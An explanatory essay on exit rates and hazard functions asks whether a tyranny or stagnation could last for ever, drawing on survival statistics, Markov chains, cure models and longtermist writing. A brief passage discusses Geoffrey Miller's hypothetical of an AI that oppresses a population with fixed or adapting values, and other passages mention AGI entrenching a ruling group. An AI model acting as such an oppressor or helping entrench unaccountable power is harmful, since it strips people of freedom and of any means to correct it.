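# Exit Rates and the Permanence of Lock-in

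## What is an exit rate, and what would make a lock-in permanent?

Some writers on the long-term future fear that humanity could fall into a tyranny or stagnation that never ends. Others reply that anything with a steady chance of ending each year, however small, will eventually end. The dispute depends on what statisticians call the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that something ends, given that it has not ended yet. For a regime or a stagnation, a plainer name is the exit rate, where "exit" means that the regime or stagnation ends while civilisation continues.

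The best-known candidate for permanence is stable totalitarianism. A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that forces its population into complete subservience to the state. 80,000 Hours' career-advice profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls such a regime "stable" if it lasts "many millennia, or even in perpetuity". Much of the worry goes back to the economist Bryan Caplan and his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat". In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long (Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years) and asked whether this was "inherent or accidental". If it was inherent, he thought, totalitarianism probably does not belong among the global catastrophic risks. On Econlib (2008), he repeated the chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand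 years and then last a thousand years or more.

The other candidate is permanent stagnation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) for a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which people have invented every major technology. Civilisation might collapse and fail to recover, level off, or repeatedly rise and collapse. In that last case, civilisation would change a great deal without leaving the stagnation.

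### Three definitions of lock-in

"Lock-in" usually means an event after which important features of the long-term future are far less open than before. People who use the term disagree about exactly which possibilities must be closed off. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could mean extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a dystopia with civilisation intact. He treats lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future have become almost impossible for anyone to change.

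*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) rejects Ord's definition because it leaves unclear for whom change must be impossible. The paper examines whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would make extremely durable institutions feasible. Applying Ord's test to such an institution requires listing the entities that might change it and the options open to each. That list becomes unclear when designers have built some of those entities to dislike the change.

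Their own definition is based on uncertainty rather than ability. A feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty before it about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability after it. The probabilities are those that an imaginary, very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. Under this definition, extinction is a lock-in, and so is the moment when independent groups of space settlers have scattered too far for anyone ever to coordinate them again. The three admit that the definition does not distinguish a society that rashly made its first guess permanent from one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so.

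In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but still finds "lock-in" an awkward word. He prefers to ask whether an effect could easily have failed to occur, whether it will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and whether it predictably changes the expected value of the future. For example, if either the United States or China became the dominant power after the creation of superintelligent AI, its system of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still matter a great deal.

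These differences limit what an argument about exit rates can show. An exit rate measures how readily a particular state of affairs ends, but lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, can occur without any lasting state. Imagine a regime that is certain to ruin its soil and collapse in its five-hundredth year, with no recovery. Its founding would settle the long-run future as firmly as the founding of an eternal empire would, even though its exit rate in year 500 is very high. The sceptic's reply therefore addresses fears that a particular state will persist, such as the fear of endless tyranny, but not the fear that a passing state will do irreversible damage.

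### "Cannot leave" and "will not leave"

Ord's wording suggests a prison, where people want to get out but can't. MacAskill points out that some of the central cases look quite different. A ruling group may keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely because, although it could change course at any time, it never does. In his extreme version, a future dictator designs the population to endorse the regime, so even surveillance is unnecessary.

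A regime can have a low exit rate because attempts to end it almost always fail, or because the person who could end it almost never wants to. If subjects who hate their regime revolt every other year, with one chance in 50,000 of success each time, the yearly chance of exit is about one in 100,000. A regime whose ruler could dissolve it with a signature has the same exit rate if the chance of the ruler wanting to in a given year is one in 100,000. Nobody could distinguish the two using only a record of how long such regimes last.

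The distinction also matters for what might change the exit rate. A shift in military power could free the unwilling subjects of the hated regime but would do little to the contented ruler, who is vulnerable instead to value drift, the gradual change of goals over time. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, notes that a government able to achieve lock-in need not choose it. A regime can therefore have all the means to make itself permanent and still have a high exit rate, because the people in charge keep changing their minds.

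### The quantities and how they fit together

Start a clock when a regime takes power, and let T be the time at which it exits. Four quantities describe its prospects.

The exit rate, written λ(t), is the chance per year of exit at time t, given that no exit has happened yet. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that the regime is still in place at time t. The total exit risk, Λ(t), is the exit rate added up over all the time that has passed. The expected duration is the average time before exit, taken over all the ways things might go. In symbols:

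S(t) = Pr(T > t)

λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du

S(t) = exp(−Λ(t))

expected duration = ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt

Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes these methods for human extinction. They also apply to exit from a lock-in, as long as we count extinction separately, as a competing way for the lock-in to end.

The second line defines the exit rate. S′(t) is the speed at which the survival probability changes. It is negative, hence the minus sign, and dividing by S(t) restricts the rate to regimes that still exist at time t. The fourth line follows from this definition. Since −S′/S is the slope of −ln S, and S starts at 1, adding up the exit rate from the beginning to time t gives −ln S(t), and solving for S(t) gives the formula. In the last line, the expected duration is the area under the survival curve because each short slice of time adds its length multiplied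 by the chance that the regime is still there. The median, which is often more informative, is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. For a regime that has already reached age t₀, the expected remaining time is the area beyond t₀ divided by S(t₀).

Suppose 100 regimes take power on the same day. Twenty fall in the first year, 16 in the second, and 8 in the third.

| Year | Standing at start | Exits | Chance of exit in the year | Exit rate λ | Total exit risk at year's end | Survival probability at year's end |
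|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 20% | 0.223 | 0.446 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.134 | 0.580 | 0.56 |

The number of exits drops from 20 in the first year to 16 in the second, but the regimes aren't getting sturdier, because 16 out of 80 is still an exit rate of 20%. The rate doesn't fall until the third year. The sceptical argument depends on distinguishing the exit rate from the number of exits, since the number can fall merely because fewer regimes are left, while the risk to each survivor stays the same or even grows.

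The values in the exit rate column are slightly higher than the percentages because λ applies at each moment to the regimes that remain. During the first year the group shrinks from 100 to 80, so the 20 exits come from about 90 regimes on average, which gives a rate of 0.22 rather than 0.20. The gap is very small when the yearly chance is small. For example, a yearly chance of 1% corresponds to a λ of 0.01005. The formula also gives the correct share of regimes still in place, since e to the minus 0.580 is 0.56.

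To estimate the expected duration, we can count regime-years. If the exits are spread evenly within each year, the regimes accumulate about 90 regime-years in the first year, 72 in the second and 60 in the third, for a total of 222, or 2.22 years per regime so far. The full average depends on the 56 survivors. It stays at 2.22 years if they all fall immediately after the third year, but a single survivor that lasts a million years would by itself raise the average for all hundred regimes to about ten thousand years.

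### Three senses of "permanent"

In the strict sense, a state is permanent if it has a positive chance of never ending. Because S(t) is e to the minus Λ(t), the survival curve levels off above zero exactly when the total exit risk over all future time is finite. If that total is 0.5, the chance of never ending is 61%. If it is 5, the chance is 0.7%, which still counts as strict permanence even though the state has a 99.3% chance of ending. A constant positive exit rate rules out strict permanence because the total risk grows without limit.

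Infinite expected duration is a weaker condition than a positive chance of never ending. A positive chance of never ending always makes the expected duration infinite, but regimes that are certain to end can also have an infinite expected duration. Suppose that half of all regimes of some kind last two years, a quarter last four, an eighth last eight, and so on. Each group adds one year to the average (half of two, a quarter of four, an eighth of eight), and there are infinitely many groups, so the average is infinite even though every regime ends and half of them last only two years.

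People often use "permanent" in another sense, to mean that the state lasts as long as civilisation does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use it this way when they write that permanent global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors keep to a narrowed set of values, "would last until the end of that civilization". In this sense, the exit rate only has to be low relative to the time civilisation has left. If civilisation has 100,000 years left, a regime with a constant exit rate of one in a million per year has a total exit risk of 0.1 and a 90% chance of lasting until the end. If civilisation has a billion years left, the same regime's total exit risk is 1,000 and its chance of lasting is practically zero.

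Some of the literature mixes these senses. Caplan's 5% refers to a government that lasts a thousand years or more. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' profile reported it as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", then objected that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. That objection is sound, but Caplan's estimate was not about perpetual totalitarianism. To have an even chance of surviving for some period, a regime needs a total exit risk of about 0.69 over that period. For a thousand years this means an average exit rate of 0.07% per year, and a regime that kept up the same average would have about one chance in a thousand of reaching its ten-thousandth year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are also interested in value lock-in that ends before civilisation does, if it lasts at least millions of years, and for a million years the even-odds rate is about one in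 1.4 million per year. Karnofsky has in mind arrangements that hold "plausibly for billions of years", which lowers the rate by another factor of a thousand or more. Evidence that a regime could meet Caplan's standard is therefore very weak evidence that it could meet Karnofsky's.

### What counts as an exit

These numbers are meaningless until someone specifies what has to end. The Kim family had ruled North Korea for 76 years when 80,000 Hours wrote its profile, and power had passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. That is two exits, or roughly one every four decades, if a change of leader counts as an exit, but none if the dynasty has to end. Zero exits in 76 years is compatible with a very low exit rate, but also with a moderate one and some luck.

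A broader description tends to give a lower exit rate. A dynasty outlasts its average member because many rulers come and go within it, and when it falls, its current ruler normally falls too. The type of rule can last longer than any ruler or dynasty. By the traditional count, ancient Egypt went through some thirty dynasties in about three thousand years and still had pharaohs at the end. But the descriptions don't always fit inside one another from narrow to broad, because an ideology can change while the party that professes it stays in office, and a ruler can convert while in power.

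China is the standard case. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller and a commenter disagreed about it under his sceptical post, *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* Miller pointed to how far the Chinese Communist Party had moved, from Mao's central planning through Deng's economic liberalisation to Xi's nationalism, without losing power. The commenter replied that the underlying logic of unlimited power had not changed at all. They could agree on the party's history and still disagree about whether an exit has occurred, because Miller is tracking policy and the commenter is tracking the type of rule.

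Miller poses a dilemma on the same basis. An AI that oppressed people on the basis of fixed values would be brittle, and its subjects would eventually evolve ways around it. An AI that adapted its values could keep ahead of them, but the goals of its oppression would then no longer be permanent. The claim about brittleness is causal, and evidence could bear on it. The claim about adaptation works only if any change of goals counts as an exit, which is a strange standard here, because people whose tyrant revises its aims every century still live under tyranny.

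A standard can also be too loose. If the survival of some government somewhere counts as persistence, humanity has been in a lock-in for thousands of years and the term is no longer useful. MacAskill warns against both this error and the opposite one, a test so strict that it excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust because that society never stays the same for long. He is concerned with values, including values that specify how they should be revised, and he thinks their persistence matters much more than that of any particular regime.

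For stable totalitarianism, an exit is the end of totalitarian rule itself, so a palace coup that installs another totalitarian does not count. The date of an exit can be hard to fix. Caplan's extracts on Econlib mention two turning points for the Soviet Union: the sharp fall in internal killing after Stalin's death in 1953, and the Communist Party's loss of power in 1991. Counting from the 1917 revolution, Soviet totalitarianism lasted about 36 years if the exit came in 1953 and 74 if it came in 1991.

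## Why does a constant yearly chance of exit mean a finite expected duration?

Start with a regime whose exit rate is the same number, λ, throughout its life. The definition −S′(t)/S(t) = λ then means that the survival probability loses the same fraction of itself in every short stretch of time. With S(0) = 1, the only curve that does this is the exponential:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The area under it is the expected duration:

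∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ

Because e^(−λt) shrinks towards zero as t grows, the chance that the regime never exits is zero.

The result can be derived with algebra alone. CORE Econ's *Leibniz 22.2.1*, a mathematical supplement to an economics textbook, models a dictator whose chance of dismissal is the same every year and calls his expected duration D. If the yearly chance is p, he serves the current year and then, with probability 1 − p, begins the next one with the same expected duration ahead of him. So D = 1 + (1 − p)D, which gives D = 1/p.

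| Yearly chance of exit | Mean duration | Median duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years | 37% |
| One in a million | 1 million years | 693,000 years | 99.9% |

About 63% of regimes fall before they reach the mean, which a few very long-lived ones pull up.

The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, used the rate in the middle row, 0.1% per year, as the chance of human extinction. At that rate, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, humanity has barely a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

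A constant rate also makes a regime's age irrelevant to how much longer it can be expected to last. The chance that a regime of age t lasts another s years is S(t + s)/S(t) = e^(−λs), which does not depend on t. Statisticians call this property memorylessness. At 0.1% per year, a regime that took power yesterday and one that has ruled for five thousand years both have an expected thousand years left.

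Few things in ordinary life have a constant yearly chance of ending, and Rodríguez writes in the lecture notes *Survival Models* that the exponential distribution by itself is "probably too simple to be useful in applications". But a constant rate is sometimes a close approximation. In biology, "Van Valen's law" holds that the extinction rate within a family of species stays constant. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* cites data on foraminifera, single-celled sea organisms, that fit a gently rising rate better. The rate only about doubles over a fortyfold increase in age, from about 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 for one forty million years old.

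### A floor is enough

The sceptic of permanence can give up the constant rate and keep the conclusion. Suppose the exit rate moves about in any way at all but never drops below some floor ε, where ε is greater than zero. By time t the total exit risk is then at least εt, so S(t) is at most e^(−εt), and the area under S(t) is at most the area under that exponential:

expected duration ≤ ∫₀^∞ e^(−εt) dt = 1/ε

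If a regime has a 30% chance of falling in a famine year and a 0.1% chance in a quiet one, its expected duration is at most a thousand years, however often famines come. If it reaches its millionth year and the 0.1% minimum still holds, its expected remaining time is still at most a thousand years.

The expected duration can be finite even if the danger isn't present every year. A regime might be perfectly safe while its ruler lives but have a 2% chance of collapsing at each succession. If a succession comes every thirty years, the exit rate is zero almost all the time, but the regime collapses at its fiftieth succession on average, so its expected duration is 1,500 years. In general, if every stretch of L years carries at least a chance q of exit for a regime that has survived so far, the expected duration is at most L/q. A ruler who never died would remove the danger of succession, and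 the sceptic would have to find another recurring one.

### Systems that jump between states

Regimes pass through good times and bad, and their chance of exit changes accordingly. Mathematicians often model such a system as a Markov chain, which moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A state is absorbing if the system can't leave it. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* uses the example of a drunkard who wanders at random between the corners of a four-block stretch, with his home at one end and a bar at the other, and stays put when he reaches either. From the middle corner, he takes four steps on average to reach home or the bar. If a chain has finitely many states and every state has some route to an absorbing one, the system is certain to be absorbed eventually.

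The proof resembles the argument about successions. Each state has a shortest route to an absorbing state. Let m be the number of steps in the longest of these routes. From any starting state, the chance of not having reached an absorbing state after m steps is less than one. Let p be the highest of these chances. After km steps, the chance of not having reached an absorbing state is at most p^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

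To apply this to a tyranny, we can treat its internal conditions as the ordinary states and everything outside it as a single absorbing state, exit. (A country might fall back into tyranny later, but we are timing the first exit.) Suppose the regime is either secure or in crisis. In a secure year it has a 1% chance of slipping into crisis and no chance of falling. In a crisis year it has a 10% chance of falling, a 40% chance of recovering and a 50% chance of staying in crisis. One crisis in five therefore ends the regime, so it goes through five crises on average. Each crisis lasts two years on average and follows an average of 100 secure years, so the regime's expected duration is 5 × 102 = 510 years.

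We can add a third condition, "sealed", which nothing can end. If a regime has one chance in 10,000 of entering it in any secure year, one regime in 21 will become sealed before a crisis brings it down. This makes the expected duration infinite, even though the other twenty fall much as before. So for a system of this kind, the dispute is about whether a sealed condition exists and whether the system can reach it.

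A condition can be absorbing even if a lot changes within it. Bostrom's endless cycle of rise and collapse, for example, is absorbing as a whole if no phase of it can lead to technological maturity. The theorem also requires a finite number of states and fixed chances of moving between them. If a regime can become a little more entrenched every year without limit, eventual exit may not be certain even though it is possible from every state.

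### Who argues this way

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start from the point that anything with a fixed risk of destruction in each period is almost certain to perish eventually. They also give a reason to believe that the risk has a floor above zero. Any finite protection leaves some random events that it can't stop. For example, if you wait long enough, quantum tunnelling will separate your head from your body. They apply this to people and stored information rather than to governments, and then look for a way round it through copying.

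Miller argues from evolution that as long as people reproduce with mutation and selection, both subjects' capacity to resist and their rulers' preferences will keep changing. He asked for any account of how humans could live under a global oppressive system for more than a hundred generations. He is proposing a reason the exit rate would stay above a floor, but it applies only while the regime leaves reproduction alone. One commenter suggested that a world government might engineer its subjects to be docile, and pointed out that multicellular bodies have controlled their own cells for several hundred million years. This comparison is weaker support for a lasting tyranny than it seems, because cancer still kills individual animals, and only multicellular life as a whole, not any one body, has lasted that long.

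Miller also wondered why such rulers would want docile subjects when they could automate the work. He thought that if the rulers had no use for subjects, the real danger would be extinction. Extinction would also end the oppression, but not through an exit.

The philosopher David Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to extinction in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model, taken from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a 20% risk per century, the whole future is worth four times as much as one century, and with a 0.1% risk it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. Thorstad argues against the view that extinction risk is very high and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable, because if the risk stays high, there isn't much future to save. In this model,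 halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

Defenders of astronomical value can defend their view by supposing that the danger is temporary. Thorstad considers a 20% risk per century for two centuries, followed by a permanently much lower risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth 1.6 centuries of value if the later risk is 1% per century, 16 if it is 0.1%, and 160 if it is 0.01%. The result depends almost entirely on the later risk, just as the bound on a regime's expected duration depends on the floor on its yearly chance of exit. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that the risk will fall so far.

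### The same standard for good and bad futures

Someone who expects extinction risk to fall towards zero in a good future must explain why a tyranny's exit rate couldn't also fall towards zero. Many of the reasons for expecting extinction risk to fall also apply to the exit rate. Thorstad discusses an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which, as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and reduce the risk. A ruling group could reason in the same way about its own security. Thorstad objects that safety is a global public good, which nations tend to leave to one another. This objection is weaker for a world tyranny, because there are no other nations it could rely on for its security.

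In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the idea that artificial intelligence might end the period of danger by putting civilisation under a single entity that could manage such risks. In that case the two questions are nearly the same, because an entity with enough control to prevent extinction might also have enough to prevent any revolt.

Extinction and tyranny may still differ, because almost nobody wants humanity to die out, whereas the subjects of a tyranny may be trying to end it. Settling other planets might also make extinction less likely while giving rebels somewhere to go. These are reasons to expect a higher exit rate under a tyranny, but they don't show that the rate stays above some fixed minimum, and the first no longer applies if the regime can shape what its subjects want.

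The sceptic must be consistent too. If every political arrangement has a minimum exit rate, free societies have one as well, and over a long enough future both free societies and tyrannies will repeatedly begin and end. The share of time people spend under tyranny then depends on the two exit rates. Suppose a free society lasts 1,000 years on average before a tyranny replaces it, and a tyranny lasts 10,000 years on average before freedom returns. Humanity would then spend about 91% of its time under tyranny, even though every tyranny ends.

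A minimum yearly chance of extinction also limits how long a tyranny can be expected to last. At the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year, a world regime with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of exit would last just under a thousand years on average. This is not reassuring, because in about 999 cases out of 1,000 the regime would end only when everybody died.

### How much the argument needs, and how long "finite" can be

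The different versions of the argument need different assumptions. To say that a regime will last 1/λ years on average, we have to know its exit rate λ and assume that nothing in its past changes that rate. The upper bound of 1/ε years allows the past to matter, since a regime may learn from every failed uprising, but it requires a known floor ε below which the exit rate never falls. To say only that the regime is certain to exit eventually, we need such a floor to exist, but we don't need to know its value. Uncertainty about the rate can still make the expected duration far longer than one divided by the average rate, or even infinite.

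All three versions fail if the rate falls towards zero quickly enough. The long history of human upheaval is the obvious reason to think it won't, but MacAskill replies in his Forethought essay that past flux doesn't entail future flux. He compares society to a roulette ball, which moves wildly while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. He thinks new technology could remove some of the main causes of change so far, such as rulers' deaths and their inability to fix their successors' values. The analogy doesn't show that society will settle, but it shows why past upheavals alone can't establish a floor for the rate.

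Even if the exit rate has a floor, a finite duration may be extremely long. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% chance of extinction per thousand years, which leaves only about a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years. The expected duration at that risk is still a hundred million years. A tyranny with an exit rate of one in a billion per year has a 61% chance of lasting another 500 million years. MacAskill estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so such a regime could well last beyond that point.

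The size of the floor therefore matters much more than its existence, and the safest reasons to believe in a floor tend to support only a tiny one. The quantum accidents that Sandberg and Armstrong mention would threaten any regime made of matter, but they are so rare that the limit they place on its duration has no practical importance. A floor of 0.1% per year would rule out most of what people fear from an endless tyranny. But to defend a floor that high, the sceptic has to rely on facts about rulers, subjects and rivals, all of which a regime would have reason to change.

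## How fast must the exit rate fall for a state to last for ever?

If the exit rate always stays above some positive level, the regime is certain to end eventually, however low that level is. A regime can therefore last for ever only if its exit rate gets arbitrarily close to zero. Even a rate that keeps falling towards zero can leave the regime certain to end, depending on how much total risk the regime accumulates as the rate falls.

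### The exact condition

Because S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), a state has a positive chance of lasting for ever if and only if its total exit risk over all future time, Λ(∞), is finite. That chance is exp(−Λ(∞)). If Λ(t) grows without limit, S(t) tends to zero and exit is certain.

A matching rule applies to dangers that come one at a time, such as successions. Let qₙ be the chance that the regime falls at the nth danger, given that it survived the earlier ones, and suppose no single danger is certain to be fatal. The regime then has a positive chance of surviving them all if and only if q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is finite. If the sum is infinite, the chance of surviving them all is zero, because 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), so the chance of surviving the first n dangers is at most e^(−(q₁ + … + qₙ)), which shrinks to zero as n grows. If the sum is finite, the q's after some point add up to less than a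 half. The chance of falling at any of those later dangers is no more than their sum, so a regime that reaches that point has a better than even chance of lasting for ever.

Exit rates from different causes add up, so each one must fall fast enough for the state to have a chance of lasting for ever. A regime that eliminated all its other dangers but kept a steady one-in-a-million yearly chance of being overthrown by mutiny would still be certain to fall eventually.

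### Three regimes that start at 1% a year

Three hypothetical regimes begin with an exit rate of 1% a year. The first keeps that rate, so its expected duration is 100 years. The second's rate after t years is 1/(100 + t), which falls to 0.1% by year 900. The third's rate is 100/(100 + t)², which falls to 0.01% by year 900.

| Exit rate | Lasts 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
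|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 90.5% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/(100 + t) | 90.9% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 100/(100 + t)² | 91.3% | 61% | 40% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

For the second regime, the total exit risk by time t is ln((100 + t)/100), which gives S(t) = 100/(100 + t). This goes to zero, so exit is certain. Simple arithmetic also shows that the total risk grows without limit. During the first 100 years the rate is never below 1/200, so those years add at least 0.5 to the total. During the next 200 years it is never below 1/400, which adds at least another 0.5, and the 400 years after that add at least 0.5 again. This pattern continues because each halving of the rate takes twice as long as the one before.

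The second regime's expected duration is infinite because the area under 100/(100 + t) grows without limit, though very slowly. If we stop counting at a billion years, the average duration is about 1,600 years, compared with about 370 million years for the third regime.

The third regime's total exit risk by time t is t/(100 + t), which approaches 1, so its chance of never exiting is e^(−1), or 37%. It is far from safe at the start, with an even chance of exiting within 226 years. In the first decade, nobody could tell it apart from the regime whose exit rate never falls.

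### Where the line runs

The second regime belongs to a family with exit rates of the form k/(c + t), where k and c are positive numbers. The survival probability is

S(t) = (c/(c + t))^k

This probability always goes to zero, so exit is certain for every member of the family. The expected duration is c/(k − 1) if k is greater than 1, and infinite if k is 1 or less. If we keep the starting rate at 1% by setting c = 100k, a regime with k = 2 lasts 200 years on average, and one with k = 1.1 lasts 1,100 years. At k = 1 the average becomes infinite, although the regime's chance of surviving any particular century does not change sharply there.

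A regime with a steadily falling exit rate has a chance of lasting for ever only if the rate falls faster than 1/t, meaning that t × λ(t) goes to zero. Because the rate is falling, it was at least λ(t) throughout the second half of the regime's life so far, so that half contributed at least (t/2) × λ(t) to the total exit risk. The total must be finite for the regime to have that chance, so the contribution from the latest half must shrink to zero as t grows, and t × λ(t) must shrink with it.

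Falling faster than 1/t is necessary but not sufficient. Let u = (100 + t)/100. An exit rate of 0.01/(u(1 + ln u)) also starts at 1% and falls slightly faster than 1/t. The survival probability is then 1/(1 + ln u), which still falls to zero, but takes about 10⁴⁵ years to reach 1%. If we square the factor (1 + ln u) in the exit rate, the rate adds up to exactly 1 over all time, and the regime has a 37% chance of lasting for ever. An exit rate that falls like 1/t^1.1 or 1/t² is also fast enough.

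The word "steadily" matters because an exit rate can keep jumping back up to a high level and still have a finite total, as long as the jumps get shorter quickly enough. Suppose a regime's exit rate is zero except during one crisis each century, when it is 100% per year. The first crisis lasts half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The total exit risk is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the regime has a 37% chance of surviving every crisis, even though its exit rate never settles to zero. If every crisis lasted half a year, the regime would be certain to fall eventually.

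Ord (2023) discusses rates that fall this fast in a footnote to *The Lindy Effect*. The standard definition of a hazard rate requires the total to grow without limit, which amounts to assuming that everything ends. Ord notes that dropping this requirement would allow infinite lifetimes. An object's chance of lasting for ever would then rise as it aged. For the third regime, that chance is 37% at the start, 61% at age 100 and 91% at age 1,000. Any non-zero chance of lasting for ever makes the mean lifetime infinite. The median is infinite only when that chance is at least a half, which this regime reaches at about age 44, although Ord says that both become infinite.

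### Patients who never relapse

Medical statisticians have long worked with survival curves that level off above zero. For example, some cancer patients never relapse after treatment, so the share still free of relapse may level off over time. *Cure models* describe such curves. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) sets out the two main types.

A mixture cure model divides patients into two groups. A share π will never relapse, and the rest all would eventually, with an ordinary survival curve Sᵤ(t). For the whole population,

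S(t) = π + (1 − π)Sᵤ(t)

A promotion time model instead uses S(t) = exp(−θQ(t)), where Q(t) rises from 0 to 1. The total risk never exceeds θ, so the share who never relapse is e^(−θ). The third regime has this form, with θ = 1 and Q(t) = t/(100 + t).

Either model can produce the same curve, but for different reasons. In the first, 37 of every 100 regimes are unbreakable from their first day and the other 63 will all end eventually. The group's exit rate falls only because those 63 drop out. In the second, all 100 regimes start equally fragile, and each becomes safer the longer it survives.

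Putter and Andersen think cure models have limited use in medicine, and both of their main objections apply to regimes. One is that patients who never relapse may have died of something else first. They examine 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died while in remission. In a cure model, patients over 30 appear slightly more likely to be cured, but they find it more plausible that older patients tend to die in remission before they can relapse. Similarly, a tyranny that never exits might have had a permanently low exit rate, or extinction might have come first.

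They also object that a flat stretch of curve may not stay flat. They simulated 5,000 patients, none of whom was cured, so all would eventually have the event. The risk of the event rose and fell in waves. When follow-up ended during a lull, the survival curve appeared to level off at around 55%, and it passed the standard statistical tests for a plateau and for sufficient follow-up. With longer follow-up, the curve dropped, then seemed to level off at about 25%, and passed both tests again.

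Other statisticians accept that "never" is an idealisation. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, note that for some cancers a relapse after 10 or 20 years is very rare but not impossible. They propose treating a study as long enough if no more than, say, 1% of the eventual relapses would come after it ends. This works for patients, who won't live long enough to have a relapse that would take 200 years, but it works much less well for a regime that might have a billion years in which to fall.

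### Lock-in escape velocity

None of this explains how a regime could make its exit rate fall so fast. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests one way, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will hold power for another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. They never need a plan for ruling for ever, because in each period they only have to secure the next.

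A rocket leaving the Earth is an apt comparison. The Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance, so escaping takes a finite amount of energy, and a fast enough rocket never comes back even though the pull never reaches zero. If the pull weakened only in proportion to distance, escaping would take infinite energy and every rocket would eventually fall back.

MacAskill doesn't put a number on "very likely", and the result depends on that number. If the stages last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, a regime passes its millionth year during the seventeenth stage and its billionth during the twenty-seventh. The table shows the chance of completing those stages under three assumptions about how likely the regime is to fail.

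| Chance of failure at each stage | Lasts a million years | Lasts a billion years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 17% | 6% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the stage number) | 70% | 67% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If the regime has a steady 10% chance of failing at each stage, it has no chance of lasting for ever. Its exit rate falls, but only about as fast as 1/t, because each stage is twice as long as the last and has the same 10% chance of failure. Making the stages longer still would extend the regime's life but would not make it permanent, since its chance of lasting for ever depends only on the failure chances. Its expected duration is nevertheless infinite, and would be finite only if the chance of failure at each stage were more than half.

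In the middle row, the failure chances approach zero, but their sum is infinite, so exit is certain. The regime has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the failure chances shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, as in the last row. If the chance of failure starts at 50% and halves at each stage, 29% of regimes still never exit.

MacAskill's main argument doesn't need strict permanence, because it concerns effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. A 17% chance of lasting a million years would be alarming enough. But his phrase "indefinite lock-in" suggests something closer to the last row, which requires each stage to make the next one sufficiently more likely to succeed than the last, rather than just likely to succeed.

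He also thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to make a regime last indefinitely. The halving case supports him. A regime that has completed three stages has ruled for 70 years and has secured only the next 80 with any confidence, yet it has a 97.5% chance of never exiting. But this figure assumes that the later improvements arrive on schedule.

### Buying stability gradually

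Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described much the same process two years earlier in *AGI and Lock-in*. A dominant group might at first invest enough to stay stable for a few decades, then use those decades to extend its expected lifespan to a few hundred years, and so on. They give three reasons why this is easier than building a permanent institution all at once. The group can spread the investment over time, and it can start before all the technology exists. It also doesn't have to decide at the outset exactly what to preserve. People who would refuse to fix their values today might still agree to make society more stable in other ways, then become surer of their values over hundreds of years. There might never be a particular moment when lock-in happened.

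They also apply the sceptic's arithmetic to entering a stable state. If the yearly chance of entering one is fixed, society will probably do so over a long enough time. Suppose that whenever a regime like the third one above falls, a similar regime replaces it. Each has a 37% chance of lasting for ever, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the first ten will. Although any one of these regimes will probably end, a civilisation that keeps producing them will probably end up with a permanent one. The same applies to good arrangements, and whichever kind becomes permanent first prevents the other from doing so.

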